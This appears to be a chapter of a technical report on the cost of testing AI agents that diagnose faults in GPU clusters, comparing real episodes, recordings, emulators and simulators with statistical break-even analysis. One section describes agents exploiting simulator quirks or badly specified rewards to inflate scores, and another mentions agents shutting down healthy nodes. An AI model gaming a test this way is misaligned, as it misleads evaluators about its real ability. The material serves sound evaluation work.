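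PrismLLM must first record that schedule. It runs the job's processes a few at a time on the available GPUs and records what each one does and which others it waits for. For a 2,048-GPU job, this took about nine hours on 32 GPUs, or $887 at the reference price. When the engineers supplied the data that processes would have exchanged, it took 64 minutes. Many groups of GPUs do identical work, so recording only one group cut the time to about a minute. In a separate stage, PrismLLM then measures how long each operation takes.

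Jia and colleagues tested the emulator against real jobs on up to 2,048 GPUs and found an average error of 0.58% in step time. They have also emulated clusters of up to 8,192 GPUs using fewer than 1% as many physical GPUs. A three-hour diagnosis test on two nodes costs $148 in GPU time, regardless of how many nodes they emulate. If two nodes are enough for both clusters, emulation therefore saves about $1,035 per episode on the medium cluster (16 nodes) and $9,314 on the large one (128 nodes).

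PrismLLM comes closer than the simulators to reproducing a fault. A user can slow chosen operations on some of the imitated GPUs, and the delay spreads through the job. Even with these delays, the average error in step time was only 0.65%. But the slow GPU exists only as a longer wait in the schedule. It has no temperature, clock speed or error counter for an agent to inspect, so it produces the kind of symptom without a defect that Clark and colleagues object to.

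Lablup cites research in which 42.5% of jobs in production clusters had workers that fell behind, mostly because of uneven workloads and pauses to clean up memory rather than faulty hardware. An emulator can reproduce the delay from any of these causes, but in a diagnosis test the agent has to identify which one caused it.

The tester can instead plant a real fault on the real node. An overheating GPU there would have real symptoms, and the imitated cluster would show how a healthy job of that size should behave. However, an agent that discovers only one node accepts commands can guess that the fault is there. To prevent this, the tester has to invent believable logs and readings for the 15 imitated nodes, which means building a small version of the interactive simulator. The emulator's code is public, and most of the $133,000 building cost is for inventing this data and connecting the emulator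 to the test software.

Jia and colleagues also list uses for which the emulator is unsuitable. It cannot reproduce congestion caused by all the traffic in a cluster, or numerical drift that develops over many steps, and it does not generate rare failures by itself. It also relies on the job performing the same operations in the same order every time. If an agent changes how the job divides the model among GPUs, the tester has to record the schedule again before the agent can see the result.

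Within those limits, the emulator suits software faults that appear only at scale. Its error in peak memory use was below 0.01%, so a job that runs out of memory on 1,024 GPUs should also run out when emulated on two nodes. A real node that starts its exchanges in the wrong order should hang, because the imitated GPUs follow the correct order.

### Checking the simulation against real episodes

Every substitute needs cluster time for checking, including those that need no GPUs to run. The basic check is to give an agent the same scenarios in both forms and see how closely the results agree. Thirty medium episodes cost

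30 episodes × 384 GPU-hours × $3.08 ≈ $35,482

Adding model usage and four days of an engineer's supervision brings the total to about $41,000. The episodes take 90 hours, so they fit in a four-day AWS booking, but at AWS's H100 price before October, the GPU cost would rise to about $64,000. The simulated halves of the pairs cost at most $5,000.

Thirty pairs of real and simulated scores give only a rough estimate of their correlation. If the correlation is 0.7, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.85. Sixty pairs would narrow the interval to 0.54 to 0.81 and cost $71,000 in GPU time. The uncertainty is greater with pass-or-fail results. The 30 episodes should cover 30 different scenarios.

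It is also better to spread the episodes over several agents. An agent that reads every log before acting may do as well with recordings as on a live cluster, while one that learns by restarting the job will do worse with recordings. Checking only the first kind of agent would make the recordings look better than they are. If agents' habits change, an old check may no longer apply, even though the simulation is the same.

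For a second check, the tester plants a fault on the real cluster, collects the logs and metrics, and looks for the same signs in the simulation. Because no agent runs and there is no repair to confirm, this takes about 75 minutes per scenario and costs $493 on the medium cluster, or about $20,000 for all 40 scenarios. A tester who has already made recordings can use them for the comparison and save the $20,000.

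For an interactive simulator, individual commands are also worth checking. The tester can run the commands that an agent typed in the simulation on the real cluster with the same fault and compare the outputs. A correct diagnosis in both places is weak evidence that the simulator matches the cluster if the agent found the cause from a message that only the simulator prints.

### Upkeep as software and chips change

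Training software changes quickly, and every change can mean more modelling for a simulator's developers. Jia and colleagues note that hardware changes too, with a new generation of GPUs roughly every two years. They criticise SimAI for relying on an imitation of the training framework, which its developers have to update alongside the real one, and Phantora for modelling GPU operations and the network by hand.

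PrismLLM avoids some of this work because it runs the real program. It can reuse the recorded order of operations after a change to a single calculation, but it needs a new recording if the job divides its work differently. Its public version supports only PyTorch jobs that use NVIDIA's communication library. It does not yet support newer programs that combine calculation and communication in one GPU operation.

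Recordings become dated. An agent can still read a 2026 log in 2029, but the error messages, drivers and chips in use may have changed by then. Re-recording ten of the 40 scenarios each year costs about $18,000, including four hours of an engineer's time per scenario. Incident questions become dated too, and a company with a busy cluster will have new ones to add.

Allowing a quarter of the software's cost for upkeep each year comes to $72,000 for the interactive simulator and $18,000 for the emulator. Over three years, the simulator's original build, two years of upkeep and a 30-episode check each year total about $598,000, excluding the cost of the scenarios. That is almost as much as the full bill for one agent on the medium cluster.

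### When the recordings become training data

If recordings are published, developers could include the evidence, and perhaps the answers, in training data. A later model might then identify a failure's cause because it was trained on the same log, raising its score without any improvement in diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues have published their benchmark, its evaluator and the agents' records, which makes their results easier to check but also increases this risk.

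Keeping some scenarios private is the usual protection, though many benchmarks don't do it well. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites an analysis of 17 agent benchmarks in which seven had no private tasks. Only five of the other ten had private tasks that differed enough from the public ones.

A tester could publish 20 scenarios and keep 20 private. If agents do much better on the public half, the recordings have probably leaked. But with five trials per scenario and an ICC of 0.5, the two halves would have to differ by about 24 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A leak with a smaller effect could go unnoticed and still change which of two agents ranks higher.

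Changing the details of a recording helps a little against memorisation. Software can renumber the nodes throughout the logs and metrics, so that a fault on node 13 becomes a fault on node 5. An agent that has memorised the original answer will name the wrong node, but will still get half the answer right if it remembers "faulty network card". Scenarios on a real cluster have the same weakness once their descriptions are public, although the cluster produces fresh logs every time.

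The only full remedy is to write new scenarios. Preparing and recording 40 of them costs about $232,000 on the medium cluster. Doing this every two years would add $116,000 a year to the cost of public recordings. A tester could delay the need for new scenarios by keeping the recordings on its own server and letting outside agents query them there, but each agent's developer would still see every log the agent opened.

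## Where real and simulated episodes break even

A simulator that costs $500,000 to build pays for itself after about 430 medium episodes if a simulated result is worth as much as a real one, which it seldom is. A simulator can have errors that more simulated runs don't correct, and testers can measure those errors only by running real episodes. Simulation is often more useful for getting more information from a small number of real episodes. Used that way, the same simulator pays for itself once it has supported testing that would otherwise take 1,200 to 3,200 real medium episodes.

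### Money alone

If one simulated episode replaces one real episode, then

**break-even episodes = fixed cost of the simulator / (real cost per episode − simulated cost per episode)**

The examples assume a fixed cost of $500,000 and a running cost of $20. The fixed cost includes the $348,000 estimated for the interactive simulator, plus an allowance for checks and a possible overrun.

| Cluster | Real GPU cost per episode | Break-even episodes | Agents, at 200 episodes each |
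|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $148 | 3,900 | 20 |
| Medium | $1,183 | 430 | 2.2 |
| Large | $9,462 | 53 | 0.3 |

Adding $20 of model usage to each real episode would lower the break-even figure for the small case to about 3,400 and barely change the others. The price of a GPU-hour matters more. At AWS's $5.19, the break-even figure for the medium case falls to about 250.

Recordings break even sooner because they cost only $83,000 to build. This takes about 70 medium episodes, or 105 if the tester also pays for the 30-episode check.

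The interactive simulator also costs about $72,000 a year to maintain and $41,000 a year to check again. Covering those costs takes 97 medium episodes a year, so a team that tests one agent every two or three years would never recover the cost of building the simulator.

### What a biased simulator is worth

Suppose an agent would diagnose 60% of failures on real clusters but 70% in the simulator. The simulator has a bias of 10 points. Running it 10,000 times gives a very precise estimate of 70%, which is still 10 points too high.

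Real episodes have the opposite weakness. They are right on average, but a small number of them gives a noisy score. The expected squared error of *n* independent real episodes is at most 0.25/*n*, and that of a simulator with bias *b* never falls below *b*². Real episodes therefore match even unlimited simulation once

**n = 0.25 / b²**

| Bias | Real episodes needed | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
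| 10 points | 25 | $3,700 | $29,600 | $236,500 |
| 5 points | 100 | $14,800 | $118,300 | $946,200 |
| 2 points | 625 | $92,400 | $739,200 | $5.9 million |

These are independent episodes. The reference suite counts as about 67 of them, which is enough to match a simulator with a 6-point bias.

A tester with one agent to measure could spend the $500,000 that builds a simulator on 423 real medium episodes instead. If those episodes were independent, their standard error would be 2.4 points, so the simulator would be the better purchase only if its bias were smaller than 2.4 points.

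Simulations in other fields commonly have biases of several percentage points. *DREAM* (2026) compares robots' real success rates with their success rates in a simulated copy of the same scene. The simulated rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. With biases that large, 13 to 51 real trials would have estimated the success rate as accurately as any number of simulated ones.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) tests customer-service agents with human users and with language models playing the users. According to a summary in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the user. A 9-point gap means that at least one of the simulated rates was off by 4.5 points or more from the rate with human users.

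The tester doesn't know the bias in advance, and measuring it takes many real episodes. Suppose the agent succeeds about half the time in both settings, and its real and simulated results differ on 15% of scenarios. Thirty pairs of real and simulated episodes would then measure the bias only to within 14 points. Measuring it to within 5 points would take 231 pairs, which costs about $273,000 for medium episodes. Those 231 real episodes alone would measure the agent's success rate to within 6.4 points, so the tester would have little need of the simulator for that agent.

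### When the ranking survives

A tester who only wants to rank agents can tolerate a simulator bias that affects them all equally. If the simulator takes 10 points off every score, the differences between agents stay the same. Given enough runs, the simulator ranks two agents correctly as long as the biases in their scores differ by less than the true gap between the agents.

In *DREAM*, the simulation ranked three robot policies (the programs that control the robot) correctly on both tasks. Its bias differed somewhat between policies and was zero for one policy on one task, so the ranking was presumably correct because the policies were far apart. Two policies 5 points apart might have been ranked in the wrong order.

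Robot researchers measure such ranking errors with the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) defines. For each policy, they take the largest gap in real scores between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then average these gaps over all policies. If three agents score 50%, 60% and 80% in real tests and the simulator swaps the first two, the measure is (10 + 10 + 0)/3, or 6.7 points. It is zero if the simulator ranks the agents correctly, even if its scores are wrong.

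In a cluster test, the bias probably differs between agents, because recordings handicap agents that restart jobs more than agents that read logs. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends judging a simulator by whether policies rank in the same order as in reality and whether they fail in the same ways. For a cluster test, the second criterion is whether an agent misses the same kinds of fault in real and simulated episodes.

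Published correlations can also mislead a planner, because many of them compare whole agents. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduces a robot leaderboard of eight policies in a simulator using 100 H100-hours, about $308 at the reference price, and the rankings match closely. But its correlation is between average scores, and it rises with the number of trials because averaging removes noise. The combined method below depends on *r*, the correlation between individual simulated episodes and their matching real ones, which can be much lower.

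### Combining real and simulated episodes

Suppose an agent attempts *n* scenarios on the real cluster and *m* in simulation, and the *m* include the same *n*. The tester starts from the real average and adjusts it:

**estimate = real average over n + α × (simulated average over m − simulated average over n)**

Suppose an agent solves 60% of 75 real episodes. In simulation, it solves 70% of the same 75 scenarios but only 66% of a larger set of 564, so the 75 were evidently a little easier than average. With a weight *α* of 0.7, the estimate falls to 60 + 0.7 × (66 − 70), or about 57%. The simulator's 10-point bias cancels out because it is in both simulated averages.

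With the best weight, *r* times the ratio of the real standard deviation to the simulated one, the variance is

**variance = σ² × [(1 − r²)/n + r²/m]**

where *σ²* is the variance of a single real result. Real episodes have to reduce the part that the simulator can't predict, and cheap simulated ones can reduce the rest. The total cost is *n* times the real cost plus *m* times the simulated cost. Choosing the ratio of *m* to *n* that makes cost times variance as small as possible gives

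**m / n = √[(real cost / simulated cost) × r² / (1 − r²)]**

and, for the same precision, a cost relative to real episodes alone of

**relative cost = [√(1 − r²) + √(r² × simulated cost / real cost)]²**

Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger (2016) derived these results in *Optimal Model Management for Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimation* for engineering models, such as a slow and a fast calculation of how far a damaged plate bends. They note the method also works for experiments and lookup tables.

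| r | Saving, small | Saving, medium | Saving, large | Simulated runs per real one, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | 1% | 6% | 2 |
| 0.5 | None | 13% | 21% | 4 |
| 0.7 | 6% | 35% | 44% | 8 |
| 0.9 | 41% | 69% | 77% | 16 |

The method saves money only if *r* is above a threshold that depends on the cost of a simulated run relative to a real one. At $20 per simulated run, the threshold is 0.65 on the small cluster, 0.26 on the medium one and 0.09 on the large one. Real episodes on the small cluster are so cheap that a mediocre simulator isn't worth running there, even if the simulator itself is free.

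This method is closely related to prediction-powered inference in statistics. The original version adds the average difference between real and simulated results to the average of the extra simulated runs, which gives the simulated results a weight of 1. If real and simulated results are equally variable, this weight helps only when *r* is above 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) adjusts the weight to the data, so a poor simulator gets less weight.

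The cost of building the simulator then has to come out of the savings:

**break-even spending on real episodes = fixed cost / saving**

On the medium cluster, a $500,000 simulator with an *r* of 0.7 pays for itself once it replaces about $1.4 million of purely real testing, or the GPU time of six reference suites. With an *r* of 0.5, breaking even takes 16 suites on the medium cluster and fewer than two on the large one.

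### How to spend $100,000

The table divides $100,000 of running costs on the medium cluster, assuming that someone has already built the simulator and prepared the scenarios.

| Plan | Real episodes | Simulated episodes | Margin | Equivalent real episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 84 | 0 | ±10.7 points | 84 |
| Both, r = 0.5 | 78 | 387 | ±9.9 | 97 |
| Both, r = 0.7 | 75 | 564 | ±8.6 | 130 |
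| Both, r = 0.9 | 66 | 1,097 | ±5.9 | 276 |

Most of the money goes to real episodes in every plan. With an *r* of 0.7, the 75 real episodes cost $88,704 and the 564 simulated ones $11,280. Spending everything on simulation would buy 5,000 runs and give a margin of ±1.4 points, but the estimate would have an unknown bias.

The plan needs 564 different scenarios, which would cost $846,000 to prepare by hand at $1,500 each. Software-generated variants of a few faults would add much less evidence. A tester can therefore get the full saving only with a large library of scenarios that many agents will use.

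A more modest plan for a tester with 40 scenarios is to simulate all 40 and run a random 20 for real. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) gives the variance for this kind of sampling from a fixed list. With an *r* of 0.7, the tester can estimate to within 11 points the score the agent would have had from one real attempt at each of the 40. Without the simulated results, the same margin would take 27 real episodes. The simulated runs cost $800 and save seven medium episodes, or about $8,300.

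Adding another kind of simulation may not help much. Suppose recordings have an *r* of 0.6 at $21 a run, and the two-node emulator has an *r* of 0.8 at $168. By Peherstorfer and colleagues' formula, the recordings alone save about 23% on the medium cluster. The emulator alone saves 19%, because its better predictions don't make up for its higher price. Using both saves hardly more than using the recordings alone. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) automates the choice of sources for tests of language models, and shifts toward more expensive and more accurate sources as the budget grows.

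### What others have saved

The best evidence on combining real and simulated tests comes from robots and cars. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had a robot arm pick up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each for the simulator. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared real drives with simulated reconstructions of them. They also compared a four-legged robot with a simulated one.

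| Test | Real–simulated pairs | Extra simulated runs | r | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, policy trained on one task | 60 | 700 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
| Robot arm, general policy | 60 | Over 2,100 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Same arm and policy, without the hardest starting position | 60 | Over 2,100 | −0.05 | None |
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 0.995 | 83% lower variance |
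| Four-legged robot, error in following speed commands | 200 | 400 | 0.07 | 0.3% lower variance |

With an *r* of 0.72 and 700 extra runs, the variance formula predicts a saving of about 48%, but the robot-arm savings are only a little over half of that. Part of the difference arises because Badithela and colleagues use conservative intervals that are guaranteed to hold in small samples, and they don't adjust the weight given to the simulator.

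The *r* of −0.05 is the most useful result for a planner. It comes from the same robot, policy and simulator as the row above, with one of the four starting positions left out. That position was hard in both reality and simulation, and it seems to have produced nearly all the correlation. A cluster simulator could similarly get a respectable *r* by making crashes easy and silent errors hard, without predicting which hangs an agent will solve.

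Luo and colleagues tried to make the four-legged robot's simulator more useful by training a small model to predict real results from simulated ones. This raised *r* from 0.07 to 0.62, but the training required 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance of the final estimate fell by only about 6%. With 30 pairs from a cluster, hardly any would be available for training.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) combined a cheap automatic grader with an expensive one to evaluate language models. The method reached a given accuracy for about 40% of the usual budget when its settings came from earlier comparisons of other models. Without earlier comparisons, it began by giving 200 examples to the expensive grader, which is as many as there are real episodes in the medium cluster's whole reference suite.

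### How high r can go

None of these correlations comes from cluster diagnosis, but variation between an agent's attempts at the same scenario limits how high *r* can be there too. The ICC (the within-scenario correlation) measures how closely two real attempts at the same scenario agree. Even a perfect simulator can't predict a real attempt better than another real attempt would, so with one run of each, *r* can't be higher than the ICC.

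At the planning value of 0.5, a perfect simulator would therefore save about 13% on the medium cluster. Averaging several simulated runs of each scenario removes some of the noise. With *k* runs, the limit becomes

**r = ICC / √[ICC + (1 − ICC)/k]**

which approaches the square root of the ICC, or 0.71. But the extra runs cost money too. On the medium cluster, two runs per scenario are best, and the saving rises only to 15%. On the large cluster, five runs per scenario save 31%.

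Badithela and colleagues also averaged simulated results over 20 slightly different starting positions for each real one. They gave the real and simulated robots the same random seed, but a tester usually can't fix the randomness of a commercial language model that way.

A pass-or-fail test with one real attempt per scenario probably can't reach an *r* of 0.9. The most consistent agent in earlier chapters had an ICC of about 0.77, which would allow a saving of about 46% on the medium cluster if the simulator were perfect. Planners should budget for an *r* of 0.5 or less.

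### Estimating r from 30 pairs

For pass-or-fail results, the tester can calculate *r* from four counts. Suppose that in 30 pairs the agent succeeds in both settings 13 times, fails in both 12 times, succeeds only on the real cluster 3 times and succeeds only in simulation twice. Then

**r = (13 × 12 − 3 × 2) / √(16 × 14 × 15 × 15) ≈ 0.67**

where the numbers under the root are the real successes and failures and the simulated successes and failures. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.83, so the saving on the medium cluster could be anything from 7% to 56%.

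Experts disagree about how much this uncertainty matters. Peherstorfer and colleagues write that a small pilot is typically enough, because small errors in *r* hardly change the best split. Stanley, Coons and colleagues warn in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling* (2026) that small pilots give poor estimates of *r* and inefficient plans. They propose a correction that limits the worst expected loss.

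In this example, if the true *r* is 0.67, the best split saves 31%. A tester who splits the budget as if *r* were 0.41 or 0.83 still saves 28% to 30%, provided the final weight is right. Misjudging *r* when splitting the budget therefore has little effect on the saving, but it has a large effect on the forecast of the saving, which a tester needs when deciding whether to build a simulator.

The weight is also uncertain, because the tester has to estimate it from the same few pairs. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the claim in *PPI++* that its method is always more efficient than using real data alone holds only for large samples. With normally distributed results and unlimited free simulation, the method helps only if *r* exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of pairs. This threshold is 0.19 with 30 pairs and 0.35 with 10.

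Mani and colleagues also find that using the same pairs to set the weight and to calculate the estimate tends to make the interval too narrow. They recommend splitting the pairs in half, setting the weight on one half and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves and averaging. This raises the threshold to 0.28 with 30 pairs.

A pilot costs almost nothing if the tester was going to run real episodes anyway. In the $100,000 plan, running a simulated twin of each of the first 30 real episodes adds $600. If *r* turns out to be too low, the tester spends the rest on real episodes and still ends up with 84 of them. Building the simulator first is the expensive mistake. Before paying for one, a tester could record a few scenarios and compare agents' results on the recordings with their real results, which gives at least a rough idea of how predictable the real results are.

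### When r differs by type of fault

A single value of *r* can hide large differences between faults, since a simulator may reproduce out-of-memory crashes well but be unable to reproduce incorrect numerical results. The tester should then rely more on simulation for the faults it reproduces well and run more real episodes for the others. The table applies this to the mix of faults suggested earlier for 40 scenarios, using invented values of *r*.

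| Fault | Share of the test | Assumed r | Best share of real episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 25% | 0.8 | 18% |
| Hangs | 30% | 0.6 | 29% |
| Slowdowns | 30% | 0.3 | 35% |
| Wrong numbers | 15% | 0 | 18% |

The tester estimates each type separately, then combines the results in the original proportions. If success rates are similar across types, this saves 21% on the medium cluster, compared with 11% for a plan that applies the average *r* of 0.47 to every type. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply the same principle to individual questions, sending more of them to the expensive grader when the cheap grader is likely to be wrong.

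Thirty pairs of real and simulated episodes are too few to show which failure types the simulator handles well. If eight of the pairs are of one type and their measured correlation is 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.94. The tester therefore has to rely mostly on knowledge of how the simulator works, for instance by never simulating failures that produce wrong numbers on software that doesn't compute those numbers.

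Bias can also differ by kind of fault. The simulated users in *Lost in Simulation* made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Such errors can cancel in the overall score and reappear when the mix of tasks changes. The paper therefore measures the gap separately at six levels of difficulty and averages the absolute gaps. A tester could do the same for the four kinds of fault.

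### When agents learn to exploit the simulator

The bias can also change after the tester measures it. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) warns that training in simulation can lead agents to exploit a badly specified reward or overfit to quirks of the benchmark. In a cluster simulator, an agent might learn that the faulty node is the only one with a complete system log.

Suppose an older agent scores 60% in simulation and 55% on real clusters, so the tester subtracts 5 points from later simulated scores. A new agent that has practised in the simulator scores 85% there and 60% on real clusters. Subtracting 5 points gives an estimate of 80% for real clusters, which is 20 points too high. The simulated scores would also rank this agent far above one that has not practised there and scores 65% in both settings, even though the second agent does better on real clusters.

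The combined method avoids this error if the tester runs new pairs with the new agent, because the real episodes then correct for that agent's bias. But the saving may disappear if the agent succeeds in simulation for the wrong reasons, because its *r* will be low. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles a similar problem in training by recalculating the split as the policy changes, and uses only the accurate source when the less accurate one isn't worth using. For a cluster test, a sudden rise in an agent's simulated score is a good reason to pay for another batch of pairs.

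### Which to buy

A simulator is most worth building when there are many agents to rank. The tester can run 200 simulated episodes with every agent, then run the full real suite on only the best two. For ten agents on the medium cluster, this costs about $1.01 million including the simulator, compared with $2.37 million to test all ten for real. The approach breaks even at 22 agents on the small cluster, 5 on the medium one and 3 on the large one. It can still eliminate the best agent if the simulator underestimates that agent more than the others, so an agent that comes a close third should get a real test too.

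Deciding whether an agent may work unsupervised requires real episodes, whatever the cluster. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that rates of unsafe behaviour are consistently higher on more realistic benchmarks than on less realistic ones that test similar risks. A simulator could similarly make an agent look safer than it is, and an agent that shuts down healthy nodes could cost far more than testing it on real episodes.

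The table assumes the $500,000 simulator except where it mentions recordings.

| Purpose of the test | Agents | Small cluster | Medium cluster | Large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show that an agent can find a fault at all | 1 | Real | Real | Real, about three episodes |
| Measure a success rate | 1 or 2 | Real | Real, plus an existing simulator if *r* is well above 0.26 | Real and simulated together if a simulator exists, otherwise real medium episodes where the fault allows |
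| Rank agents | 2 | Real, same scenarios | Real, same scenarios | Real, same scenarios |
| Rank agents | 3 or 4 | Real | Real | Simulate all, then real for the best two |
| Rank agents | 5 to 21 | Real | Simulate all, then real for the best two | Simulate all, then real for the best two |
| Rank agents | 22 or more | Simulate all, then real for the best two | Simulate all, then real for the best two | Simulate all, then real for the best two |
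| Catch mistakes in new versions of one agent | Many versions | Recordings, with occasional real checks | Recordings, with occasional real checks | Recordings, with occasional real checks |
| Decide whether an agent may work unsupervised | 1 | Real | Real | Real medium episodes, plus large ones for faults that need the scale |
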